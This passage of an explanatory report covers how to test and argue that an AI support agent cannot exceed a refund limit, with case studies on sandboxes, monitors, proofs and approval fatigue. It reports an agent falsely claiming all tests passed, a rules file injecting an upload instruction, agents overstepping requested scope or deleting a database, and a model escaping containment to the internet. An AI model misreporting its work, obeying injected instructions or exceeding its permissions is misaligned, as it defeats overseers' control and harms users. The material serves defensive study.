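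A test also needs records that don't depend on the agent's own account. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex CLI reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, while more than half of the hidden tests failed. It was reporting on tests it had written, which did pass. Dhuri's program for searching the agents' messages was also unreliable, flagging only 7 of the 28 runs in which an agent had asked a person before taking a destructive action.

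The test software also mistakenly left access keys for four AI providers where every agent could read them, and one run printed all four. No agent used another provider's key. The network limits were a barrier to doing so, because each agent's container could reach only its own provider and the mock service.

### What a clean set of runs can show

When a tester does measure a model's behaviour, the number of runs limits what a clean result can show. Let *p* be the chance of a violation in one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

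*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

A model that violated the rule in more than about 1.5% of runs would have less than a 5% chance of producing 200 clean runs.

| Runs without a violation | Highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 15 | 18% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 runs, 3 divided by *n* is a good approximation of the upper limit. Dhuri's upper limit of 22% for 15 runs comes from a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one. Either method is acceptable if the tester says which one they used.

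At a rate of 1.5%, a shop with 10,000 similar conversations a month would have about 150 violations. The true rate could also be zero, and 200 clean runs aren't enough to distinguish the two rates. The bound applies only to conversations like those tested.

These figures describe the model, or a filter that relies on a model's judgement. A fixed rule in the payment service needs different testing. If the service refuses $150 once because the total is over $100, sending the same request another 199 times adds little. The tester would learn more from 200 different requests, with unusual amounts, other tools and other credentials. The formula doesn't apply to these requests, because the tester chose them rather than drawing them at random from those an attacker might send.

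Timing faults are an exception, because repeating the test helps to find them. A faulty check might let through two refunds sent together only when they arrive within a few thousandths of a second of each other. By the same formula, if 200 pairs of simultaneous requests produce no violation, the fault could still affect up to about 1.5% of such pairs.

### Removing one permission at a time

Every permission an agent holds is another possible path to test, so it helps to remove unneeded permissions. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for such permissions by experiment. The system is meant to detect malicious rules files in software projects, which may tell a coding agent to do something unrelated to its task.

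In the paper's main example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, but the rules file includes an instruction to upload an archive to another computer first. A language model translates the file's instructions into three permissions: read the archive, run the transfer program, and connect to the other computer. Aletheia runs the task once with all three permissions, then three more times, each in a fresh copy of the project with a different permission missing. Testing a file with *n* permissions therefore takes *n* + 1 runs.

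The agent receives the same instructions in every run, including the instruction to upload the archive. Only the sandbox changes. Let *C* be the full set of permissions and *C*₋ₚ the same set without permission *p*. Aletheia calls *p* unnecessary for the task if three conditions hold:

- the finished work passes the functional tests under *C*
- the finished work passes the same tests under *C*₋ₚ
- the agent can do strictly less under *C*₋ₚ than under *C*

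The condition about reduced access prevents a misleading result. Suppose the agent has one permission to read the archive and another to read the whole folder that contains it. After the first permission is removed, the agent can still read the archive through the second. A successful run would then look like evidence that the agent doesn't need the archive, even though the agent could read it throughout.

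Shi and colleagues tested 314 malicious rules files and 85 harmless ones. Aletheia flagged all the malicious files and three of the harmless ones. A complete test of a harmless file took about 44 seconds and cost 22 cents on average. But every test used the same small renaming task, which needs little access, so it was relatively easy to show that extra permissions were unnecessary. A task that legitimately needs the network would be harder to judge.

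Aletheia assumes, without testing, that the sandbox blocks whatever the configuration excludes. The agent may finish the task without ever attempting the upload, so a scripted caller still has to confirm that the upload is blocked. The results also apply to only one permission at a time. If an agent has two editing tools and can finish with either, Aletheia will find each unnecessary, but removing both could make the task impossible. A failed run doesn't prove that a permission is needed, because the agent may have failed for another reason.

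The shop could use the same method on its goodwill tool. It would run typical complaints with the tool available, then repeat them after removing both the tool and its permission to pay. If staff judge every complaint properly resolved both times, the shop can consider leaving the tool out. Removing it would close one path around the refund limit, provided the payment service then rejects a goodwill payment requested by a script.

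### Testing again after changes

A test result applies to the system as it was on the day of the test. The shop needs to repeat the scripted tests when it adds a tool, changes a credential, or updates the harness or the payment service. It should also run them on a schedule, because an administrator can widen a credential's permissions without releasing new software. Boundary-Bench similarly repeats its probes in every new sandbox because each one could have its own fault.

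A new model doesn't change the payment service's limit, but a more capable one may find a way around it that nobody listed, or exploit a sandbox flaw that earlier models couldn't. AI companies face this problem when they train and evaluate their own models.

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes how the company then used its strongest models to attack the barriers around its training systems. The models' findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways for supposedly isolated tasks to communicate.

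According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment by attacking it. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically.

Using models to attack a restriction complements scripted tests. A script can quickly confirm that a known gap is still closed, but it tries only what its developer thought of. Attacking models can search for new gaps, although finding none doesn't show that none exist. When they find one, engineers can add it to the scripted tests to catch any later change that reopens it.

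### A test plan for the refund limit

The shop can begin with a test copy of its system that has the same settings as the live one, and test orders worth $140 each. The scripted caller runs under the agent's account. It uses a fresh order for each test, and the tester compares the payment service's records with the expected result:

| Attempt | Where the caller sends it | Expected payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
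| $150 | Refund tool | None |
| $60, then $60 in a new conversation | Refund tool | $60 only |
| $60 and $50 at the same moment, on 200 orders | Payment service | Only one of the two on each order |
| $100.01, a negative amount, or no amount | Refund tool and payment service | None |
| $150 | Goodwill tool | None |
| $150 from a separate script with the agent's credential | Payment service | None |
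| $80 on Ben's order with Ana's login token | Payment service | None |
| $150 with any other credential the agent's account can read | Payment service | None |
| $80 on Ana's own order with Ana's token | Refund tool and payment service, on separate orders | $80 |
| $60, then $40 | Refund tool | $100 |
| $140 from a member of staff | Staff software | $140 |

The last three rows are permitted controls. If Ana's token works for Ana's order but not for Ben's, the tester can rule out an expired token as the reason for the refusal. The staff refund confirms that the limit applies only to the agent. For the row about other credentials, the tester first has to search every file and setting that the agent's account can open. A staff credential found there counts as a failure even if the service refuses it that day.

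The tests that fail can help show where a restriction is enforced. If the refund tool rejects a $150 refund but the service pays it when a separate script makes the request, the limit exists only in the tool. If the service pays two refunds of $60, it is checking each amount without keeping a total.

Next, the tester removes the refund sentence from the prompt and asks the real agent for $150 refunds in many ways. The tester counts a conversation as evidence about the payment service only if a forbidden request appears in the service's log. If the agent refuses to try, or the tool blocks every request, the scripted results remain the only evidence about the service. The tester then restores the sentence and runs ordinary complaints to check that the agent still grants the refunds it should.

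Any forbidden payment should stop the release until the shop fixes the cause and repeats the whole plan. After release, the shop can run a small daily probe on the live system, whose settings may differ from those of the test copy. Each day, a script places a new $140 order with the shop's own card and requests a $101 refund through the agent's credential, which the service should refuse. The script then requests a $1 refund, which the service should pay. If the $101 refund goes through, the money returns to the shop's card, and the script disables the agent's refund credential until someone finds out why.

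## Assurance arguments for a restriction

Suppose every attempt in the shop's test plan produces the expected payment. An auditor will want to know what these results prove. One test showed that the agent can't get $150 out of the payment service through the goodwill tool. That supports the broader claim that the agent can't do it through any tool, but only if the tester knew about every tool.

An assurance case contains a claim about the system, the evidence for the claim, the reasoning that connects the two, and the assumptions that the reasoning needs. Engineers write similar cases for railways and nuclear plants, where nobody can test every situation in advance.

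Writing the case can also reveal missing tests. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) proposes a ledger that marks each requirement as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed. The assessor first decides what would establish each requirement, such as a proof that covers every run or a clean result on a named set of tests. In the shop's ledger, "the agent can't alter the limit" would be unaddressed because nothing in the test plan tries to change the limit or reset an order's total, a gap that a count of passes and failures wouldn't show.

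### The argument for the refund limit

The top claim is that no output of the support agent can cause refunds totaling more than $100 on one order. The shop has to define "cause", because the agent could write a note that persuades a manager to refund $140. If the shop treats that refund as the manager's decision, the case should list this as an assumption, along with the assumptions that the database's locks work as documented and that the payment service's administrators are honest.

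Six claims support the top claim:

| Supporting claim | Suitable evidence | What would defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every path to a refund runs through the check | A list of everything that can move money, starting from the payment service, and a scripted attempt on each path | A bulk-refund upload that skips the check |
| The agent can't alter the check | The permissions of the agent's account, and failed attempts to change the limit, the totals and the service's code | A new tool that edits order records, if the refund total is in the same record |
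| The rule says what the shop intended | Staff decisions on awkward orders, which they make before seeing what the service does | An order that the rule treats differently from the staff |
| The check applies the rule correctly | Code review, proofs, and tests with odd amounts and simultaneous requests | One payment that takes the total above $100 |
| No other credential lets the agent into the payment service | The service's list of valid credentials, and a search of everything the agent's account can open | A staff token in a log file |
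| The live system is the one that the shop tested | A comparison of versions and settings, and the daily probe | A live setting that records violations without blocking them |

These six claims are enough because the agent could exceed the limit only if at least one of them were false. Suppose the agent caused refunds totaling more than $100 on an order. Some refund must have taken the total past the limit. If that refund never reached the check, the claim about paths is false. If the check treated it as a refund by someone else, such as a manager, the claim about credentials is false. Otherwise, the check examined the refund as the agent's and approved it, which means that the agent had altered the check, the live check differed from the tested one, the check misapplied its rule, or the rule allowed something the shop meant to forbid.

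The top claim needs all six. Suppose, for illustration, that the shop is 95% confident in each one. If the doubts are independent, its confidence in all six together is only

0.95^6 ≈ 0.74

or 74%. However the doubts are related, the figure must lie between 70% and 95%.

An average score is therefore a poor way to combine the claims, because high scores on five can hide the failure of the sixth. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, tested a similar problem by applying two rules to invented file changes that a coding agent might propose. The strict rule refused a change if any mandatory check failed. The scoring rule added up weighted warning signs and refused a change if the sum reached a threshold. With weights and a threshold from a vendor's published example, the scoring rule let through 56 of the 63 changes it should have blocked, while the strict rule let through none. The scoring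 rule matched the strict rule only when the threshold was low enough for any single warning to reach it.

Evidence can also look stronger than it is when two pieces share a source. Huang analysed 456 recorded runs of a customer-service agent. A warning monitor flagged 161 of the runs that the benchmark's scoring had failed. If the two methods had been independent, the expected number would have been 93. Huang attributes this agreement to shared labels and doesn't count it as independent confirmation. A test script that reads the refund limit from the payment service's settings would have the same fault. If someone typed 1000 instead of 100 in those settings, the service would pay a $900 refund and the test would still pass.

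### Non-bypassability

Product certifiers have a standard way to argue about paths around a check, set out in the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. An evaluator can't examine every function of a large product, so the developer has to explain why examining the security functions is enough. According to the Joint Interpretation Library's guidance, *Security Architecture requirements (ADV ARC)*, the standard requires this because without a sound architecture, "the entire TOE functionality would have to be examined", where TOE (target of evaluation) means the product.

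JIL's *Security Architecture requirements (ADV ARC) Apdx1* lists four general properties of the security functions, which apply to the shop as follows:

- Non-bypassability means that nothing can get around the security functions. No refund leaves the payment service without the limit check.
- Self-protection means that untrusted programs can't change or disable those functions. The agent can't edit the limit or the totals.
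- Domain separation keeps the security functions apart from untrusted programs. The payment service and the agent run on different machines under different accounts.
- Secure initialization means that the system reaches a secure state before it starts work. The payment service accepts no refunds until it has loaded the limit.

Secure initialization suggests another test that the shop's plan lacks, which is to restart the payment service while the scripted caller keeps requesting $150.

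If all four properties hold, an auditor can judge the limit by examining the payment service and the barriers around it, without studying the language model.

A claim that a restriction cannot be bypassed may depend on how the software is installed, even if it is worded as a property of the software itself. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes ARM, a proxy that checks tool calls between an agent and its MCP servers, mainly to stop the agent from passing on what it learns from a refusal. Chinaei first writes that ARM achieves complete mediation because it is the only proxy between the two sides and there is no other path in that deployment. Chinaei later acknowledges that this depends on someone routing every tool call through the proxy, which is "not a property that code alone can guarantee".

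The two statements are consistent, but an engineer who copied only the first into an assurance case would present an assumption as a result. ARM's three attack scenarios and 45 unit tests can't verify that assumption, because they test only ARM's decisions about the calls it receives. The assumption is harder to maintain for agents that don't use MCP, because their developers have to call ARM's checking function before each tool runs, and a single omission lets a tool run unchecked.

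An engineer can replace much of this assumption with evidence. They can configure the tool servers to accept only the proxy's credential and run the agent in a network whose only exit is the proxy, as in the *Stop Means Stop* demonstration. A script run in the agent's place can then test whether it can connect directly.

For an exact guarantee, Huang adds that the gate must check the same state that the system uses when it acts, besides receiving every relevant call. Suppose the payment service reads refund totals from a backup copy of its database that lags by a second. Every refund would go through the check, but two quick refunds of $60 could both succeed.

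### A checklist requirement as evidence

Auditors can take many of their checks from OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, a catalogue of 191 testable requirements. It has chapters on access control, agents, MCP and change control. Each requirement belongs to one of three levels, and OWASP recommends at least the second for most production systems.

A shop that meets a requirement still has to work out which claim that supports, and how strongly. For example, requirement 9.4.3 in version 1.0 is to "verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." Regular rotation is weak evidence that the agent can't use a credential it finds, because the agent could use it before it is replaced. The PocketOS agent deleted a database in only nine seconds. The credential search in the shop's test plan is stronger evidence.

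### What a formal proof covers

A proof can be very strong evidence that a check applies its rule correctly, because it covers every input that meets its assumptions, not just a sample. But the proof may cover only one component, or a different property from the one the shop needs.

*Agenra* describes a system with a core written in Lean that allows or denies each tool call. Its developers proved that the core allows a call only if both the user's and the application's permissions cover it, and that no permission exceeds its quota. A Python program translates the policy, passes calls to the core and runs the tools. The paper lists each proved claim alongside what must still be trusted, and states that none of the proofs verifies the complete integration. For example, every theorem about the core would still be true if the Python program submitted an $80 refund to the core for approval and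 then ran an $800 one.

The developers also have to describe the tools accurately. In one experiment, a tool performed more actions than its registration declared, and the monitor allowed an undeclared deletion. The claim that the agent can't alter the check has a separate weakness. Agenra uses a Python mechanism to keep the agent away from the monitor's data, but according to the paper, this mechanism doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code. A shop whose agent can run its own code would need to put the monitor in a separate process or on another machine.

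*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) applies proof to restrictions on agents that run shell commands. The system runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system and holds back its network requests. It records the command's system calls and translates them into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as reading, copying or uploading a file. A monitor written in Lean checks these actions against a policy, and the system makes the command's effects permanent only if the policy allows the actions. The researchers proved seven properties of their policy for runs of any length, including that secret data reaches only local hosts.

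These proofs are about the abstract actions. If Tether failed to detect that a command had copied a secret file, the copy could keep the label "public", and the verified monitor would correctly apply its rules and allow the upload.

Sistla and colleagues therefore tested the translation. They generated sequences of file operations, carried them out with randomly chosen commands, and checked whether the monitor reached the same decision as for the true sequence. They also had a language model attack the system. The testing exposed gaps in the tracing, such as missing support for hard links, which are extra names for the same file. The attacks' success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether. The 0% figure comes from ten tasks of up to 15 rounds each, and a second model discarded any command outside Tether's intended scope.

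On recorded runs from two benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs within its scope and 4.7% of the harmless ones. Sistla and colleagues had refined the policy using benchmark runs, so a new user may get worse results.

| | Agenra | Tether |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the monitor checks | Tool calls, before the tool runs | Actions that Tether infers from a command's system calls, before the effects become permanent |
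| What the Lean proofs cover | The core respects permissions, quotas and approvals | The policy never allows certain outcomes, such as sending secret data to outside hosts |
| What remains on trust | The Python program, the tools' declared effects, and Lean's compiler and runtime | The operating system, the tracing and network layers, the translation into abstract actions, and Lean itself |

Tether's proved properties include "non-bypassability of requirements", which is narrower than non-bypassability in the Common Criteria. Tether's property means that if one policy includes another as a requirement, no other rule can override the required policy's refusals. The proof covers how policies combine, but it doesn't show that every action reaches the monitor.

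The refund limit also shows how a proved property can be weaker than the claim. In Agenra, the shop could permit one refund of up to $100 on each order, but Agenra's quotas last for only one task. If the shop treated every conversation as a new task, a customer could collect $100 on the same order in each conversation, and the proofs would still hold. The proofs also assume that the system handles one call at a time.

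Even a carefully written check may lack the information it needs. Huang proves that if a checker cannot distinguish two situations that require opposite answers, it must get at least one of them wrong. A check that reads only the amount cannot distinguish the first $60 refund from the second.

### Whether the rule matches the intention

Proofs and tests can show that a service follows its rule, but the rule may differ from what its author meant. In Agenra's main example, an agent has to send the public parts of a private report to Alice. The original policy let the agent send Alice any public text. A stricter policy required the text to come from the tool that removes private fields, but the agent could still run that tool on an attacker's document. A further rule then required the tool's input to be the private report.

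The refund limit could have a similar gap. If the agent can create a replacement order, the new order has its own number and its own $100 limit. A shop that meant "$100 per purchase" would be enforcing the wrong rule. People who didn't write the rule are best placed to find such cases, because they can decide what should happen with replacements, split orders and foreign currencies before they see how the payment service treats them.

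The case also needs a claim that the agent can still make permitted refunds. Agenra's analysis program returns the verdict "vacuous" if it finds no violation of a policy but also no way to complete useful work.

### Design and operation

Auditors distinguish a control's design from its operation. A control is suitably designed if it would prevent the problem when it works as described. It operates effectively if it worked that way throughout the period under review. In SOC 2, a common type of audit for companies that handle other firms' data, a Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers their operation over a period, often six months or a year.

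The $100 refund limit can fail in design or in operation. A payment service that checks each refund separately may run all year without a fault, but its design allows two $60 refunds, which together exceed the limit. A service that keeps a running total has a suitable design, but it fails in operation if an administrator switches off blocking for a busy weekend.

Code reviews, proofs and tests on a copy of the system mostly provide evidence about its design. The shop needs records from the live system for evidence about its operation, including the daily probe results and a history of every change to the settings. Without the history, a probe at noon would miss an administrator who switched off the limit for three hours that evening.

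The shop can also add up all refunds made under the agent's credential for each order. Any total above $100 proves that the control failed. If no total exceeds $100, the auditor should check the service's log for refusals.

### Evidence that expires

Evidence can remain accurate but stop being relevant. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, separates these two conditions. A piece of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if

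Valid(*e*, *t*) and Applicable(*e*, *X*ₜ)

where *X*ₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. Suppose the shop starts selling in Britain. Its earlier tests still correctly describe how the payment service handles dollars, but they don't show what it does with pounds. The evidence has stopped covering all the shop's orders, even though nobody has changed the agent.

Different changes affect different parts of the case:

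| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that still applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new language model | Measurements of how often the agent attempts forbidden refunds, and the search for unknown paths | Scripted tests of the payment service's rule |
| A new tool | The list of paths and the agent's permissions | Scripted tests of the payment service's rule |
| A new version of the payment service | Tests and proofs of its rule, and its list of valid credentials | The search for credentials in the agent's files |
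| A new currency | Tests of amounts, and the staff's review of the rule | The search for credentials in the agent's files |

Small changes to permissions are easy to misjudge. *Agenra* gives the example of an agent that may delete A once and B once. The system uses the first permission that fits, and the permission for B is listed first. A developer then widens the permission for B to cover either A or B. If the agent deletes A, it now uses up the widened permission. It can then delete A again, which was forbidden before the change, but it can't delete B, which was allowed.

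Other changes remove a restriction without disrupting permitted work. When the developers raised the quota in the report example from one email to two, every permitted workflow still succeeded, but the agent could send a second email if a reviewer approved it. A team that repeated only its tests of permitted work wouldn't have noticed that the restriction was gone.

Zabolotnii proposes "runtime assurance contracts", which connect evidence to an agent's permissions while the agent works. The system records which versions of the rules, context and components a reviewer approved. The approval lapses if any of these changes before the action, or if the action's input or output changes. An unknown result from a mandatory check also blocks the action.

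In 18 hand-written scenarios, the full contract always gave the specified answer, while a version that kept old checks and approvals after a change gave it in 13. Because Zabolotnii wrote both the scenarios and the expected answers, the result shows only that the program follows its specification. In a later test with 72 attempted actions, a separately written approval system with the same features did as well as the contract. The benefit seems to come from tracking versions and approvals, which a company could do without adopting this format.

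Shajari would also adjust an agent's authority as the evidence changes. For example, if a market crash created conditions outside those in which a company had evaluated its trading agent, the system could lower the agent's trading limits, require human approval or allow the agent only to make recommendations. Each change in authority advances a version number. If the system approved a trade under version 41 and the trade is still in a queue when version 42 begins, the final check rejects it. A prototype rejected such trades before they reached a simulated broker, though this is evidence about only one implementation in one field.

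The shop could use a simple form of this idea by having its deployment software record the tested versions of the payment service, settings, tools and credentials. If a live version differed, the payment service would send the agent's refund requests to staff until the tests passed again. Customers might wait longer, and Zabolotnii warns that blocking by default can cause harm through delays and denied service. The software could also fail to detect a change, for example if an administrator edited the limit directly in the database without changing any version number.

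### Can an assurance case be decorative?

An assurance case doesn't stop any refunds, because writing one doesn't change how the payment service behaves. The people who write the case may also want to release the agent, and they can choose evidence that supports releasing it. If the shop then presents the document as a safeguard, it is decorative, like a prompt rule that the shop presents as a control.

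In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the main dangers. The people responsible had treated the safety case as paperwork and assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A shop whose agent has gone a year without exceeding the refund limit could easily assume, for the same reason, that the limit is enforced.

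Zabolotnii's study shows how much a result can depend on who writes the tests. An early version of the paper reported 280 cases, but a review found that most were near copies of one another. Zabolotnii rebuilt the set with 174 distinct cases, including 87 changes that the system should have stopped. Seven of those 87 got through at first, and none did after Zabolotnii improved the checks. Then a model from another company wrote new cases without seeing the checks, and 35 of its 79 forbidden changes got through.

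Nineteen of those 35 were not real failures. Two came from errors in the test software, 11 contained placeholder passwords that the scanner is designed to ignore, and six were outside the checks' intended scope. That left 16 failures among 62 relevant cases, or about a quarter. An assurance case that cited only the earlier result of 0 out of 87 would have been accurate but misleading.

The objection is a good reason to distrust a case that only its writers have tested, but a weaker reason not to write one, because without one the shop would still rely on the same assumptions and leave them unstated. The shop can make the case more useful by deciding in advance what would defeat each claim, then asking someone outside the development team to look for it. If that person finds a way to exceed the limit, the shop should disable the agent's refund credential until it has fixed the fault.

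If a failed check automatically disabled the credential, the assurance case would become part of the control, but the shop would still need the outside tester. In Zabolotnii's blind test, the strict rule and the best-tuned score let through the same changes, because neither could respond to a problem no check had detected.

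## Where an enforced restriction still falls short

Suppose fraudsters invent complaints about 3,000 orders, and the support agent refunds $99 on each. The payment service enforces the limit of $100 per order exactly as the tests and the assurance case predicted, but the shop still loses $297,000. Even an enforced limit is adequate only if keeping to it prevents the harm that the shop cares about.

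### Harm within the rules

The shop could also cap each customer's refunds per year and send refunds only to the card that paid for the order. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives the similar example of a cap on how much an assistant may transfer to any one recipient in a day. *RATION* (2026) describes a system that derives some of its limits from records of similar earlier tasks. One such limit is the number of calls the agent may make in one task to write data or execute something.

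Each new limit covers only a pattern that someone has thought of. A fraudster with 50 accounts can get around a per-customer refund cap. A daily cap on all refunds would limit the total loss, but it would also block refunds to honest customers in a week when a supplier ships a batch of broken lamps.

An agent can also do too much when nobody is attacking it. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permissions they give to agents and surveyed another 115. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others. The agent's permissions allowed those changes because they were wider than the request.

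### Rules that users write themselves

One possible remedy is to let users set their own rules, since they know what they want. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were needed for the day's tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, posting publicly that the user was travelling, or reading the user's private messages.

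Yan compared three designs. In the first, participants approved or denied every action. In the second, a model let eight actions run and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. In the third, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

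| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User's own rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average prompts per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

The people who wrote their own rules had the least protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model review, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

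The rules worked as written, and every "never" rule blocked the actions it covered. But participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they usually said yes when asked. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. The firm rules, "allow" and "never", together blocked 67% of the overreach actions they decided, while participants refused 33% of those they were asked about. People who choose firm rules may differ from people who don't, so this comparison doesn't prove that firmer rules would have protected everyone.

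The clearest case is access to private information, where both actions were overreach and "never" would have stopped them without blocking anything useful. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". They were setting a general rule without knowing what would come up that day, and "never" rules for other kinds of action also blocked 11 necessary actions.

The day was scripted, and nobody's money or data was at risk. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment, though the result was similar among the 94 participants who had been randomly assigned. The study doesn't show why people with their own rules approved more overreach, and it didn't test narrower rules, such as "allow messages to people I have written to before". But it shows that a system can enforce a user's rules perfectly and still protect the user poorly if the rules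 leave the important decisions open.

### Purpose and entitlement

Some restrictions concern the reason for an action, but a downstream system receives only the action. Suppose the shop allows the agent to use a customer's address only to deliver an order. The database receives the same query whether the agent is tracing a parcel or building a marketing list.

Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) studied this problem in hospitals in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*. In their example, a physician sends a patient's record to a private practice that the physician owns. Hospital rules allow this for treatment but not for profit, and the physician would send the same file either way. The paper counts an action as being for a purpose if the person chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. An auditor can't observe the plan, but can model the situation and work out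 which actions the best plans for treating the patient would include. If none of those plans includes sending the record, the physician didn't send it for treatment. If at least one does, the auditor knows only that treatment was a possible reason.

An auditor can therefore sometimes rule out a purpose, but can never confirm one with certainty. The method also assumes that people plan rationally, so an agent that looked up an address by mistake would appear to have had some other purpose.

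Stating the purpose more precisely helps a little. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) gives the example of a company that collects email addresses "for the purpose of communication", which would permit both billing and marketing. But even a precise purpose has to become a limit on something that a system can recognize, such as an amount, a recipient or a source of data:

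| Restriction | Limits that a system can enforce | What still needs judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use addresses only for delivery | The delivery tool sends the address straight to the carrier, and the agent never receives it | Whether the parcel needs sending |
| Read orders only to resolve the current complaint | The agent can read only this customer's orders, and only while the conversation is open | Whether the complaint required that order |
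| Refund only customers who are entitled to it | The order exists, the customer paid for it within the last 60 days, and the money returns to the same card | Whether the lamp really arrived broken |
| Send personal data only to people who need it | The agent can write only to approved recipients | Whether this recipient needs this data |

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes another approximation, which limits the agent to tools that the current request justifies. If a customer only asks when a parcel will arrive, the refund tool would be unavailable. The paper notes that limiting the tools doesn't prove that every later use of the retrieved data serves the same purpose. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* also points out that an action can be relevant to a task without being authorized. In Yan's study, the assistant read the user's bank transactions to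 help with the trip budget. The transactions were relevant, but nobody had asked the assistant to read them.

Ray works out which rules a check can enforce if it runs before each action and can't undo anything afterwards. Every violation of such a rule has to occur at a specific action, and the check has to be able to recognize that action from what has already happened. A spending cap and "send nothing after the user withdraws access" both qualify. "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" can't be enforced this way, because nothing is wrong when the payment goes out, and the check can't reverse the payment if the confirmation never comes.

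A program can only partly enforce the rule "Never email personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list." It can compare the recipient with the list, but a fallible judge has to decide whether the text contains personal data. For any given share of forbidden emails that the judge misses, it must wrongly block at least a certain share of permitted ones, and Ray shows that no rule using the same information can do better. Better information can improve this trade-off. For example, the shop would probably learn more about a broken lamp by asking for a photograph than by having a second model reread the complaint.

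Many ordinary business rules need no such judge. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) sorted the rules for three test agents: an airline's customer service agent, an in-car assistant and a medical records assistant. Ordinary code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules (74%) that applied to the agents' behaviour, and 88 of those needed only simple measures, such as checking a call's arguments or requiring the user to confirm. A model wrote the rules for the medical assistant, so the 74% is a rough guide to what real companies would find.

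The remaining rules concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. For example, "do not proactively offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it" requires common sense because customers can ask in countless ways. Hong and colleagues suggest that a developer could let a program enforce this rule by blocking the compensation tool until the customer types the exact word "compensation". That block would frustrate a customer who wrote "I want my money back".

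When a rule needs a model's judgement, the acting agent may take an action that it would judge harmful if asked. *SEAM* (2026) gave agents tasks on websites in which the final confirmation would cause harm, such as booking an MRI scan for a patient with a pacemaker. When asked directly about the same pages, models that could reason before answering said to stop in 90–97% of the harmful tasks and in 9–15% of matching harmless ones. When acting, they caused the harm in 18–51% of the harmful tasks, and in most of those cases they had said "stop" when asked. This is a reason to ask a separate model about the action and have software block it if the answer is "stop", although that check would still miss some harms and block some legitimate work.

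### Approval by habit

The other option is to ask a person, such as a manager who approves refunds above $100. That protects the shop only if the manager reads each request.

Many people don't read permission requests carefully. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of those who answered questions about these requests said they read them carefully, 20.6% approved by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. One interviewee who worked under deadlines described reading nothing, testing the result and shipping it. These are self-reports, so they may overstate how careful people are. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports involved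 both.

Anthropic has measured the same habit in Claude Code, where users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most of those commands were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. A test with dangerous commands is better evidence. Hyrax reports that human testers caught 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), while a model that reviewed the same commands blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed level.

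Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption, used these results to justify having a model replace routine approvals. The results do suggest the model is a better reviewer than a tired person. But 116 dangerous commands got past it, so its review is not an enforced restriction.

Asking for human approval more often can make review less effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of the shop's 1,000 refund requests are fraudulent. If the shop sends all 1,000 to one manager, who soon stops reading them and catches 20% of the fraud, the manager stops two fraudulent requests. If it sends only the 50 most suspicious requests, which include eight of the fraudulent ones, and the manager reads closely enough to catch 90% of those eight, the manager stops about seven. An attacker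 could also deliberately tire the manager with many harmless requests before sending a harmful one.

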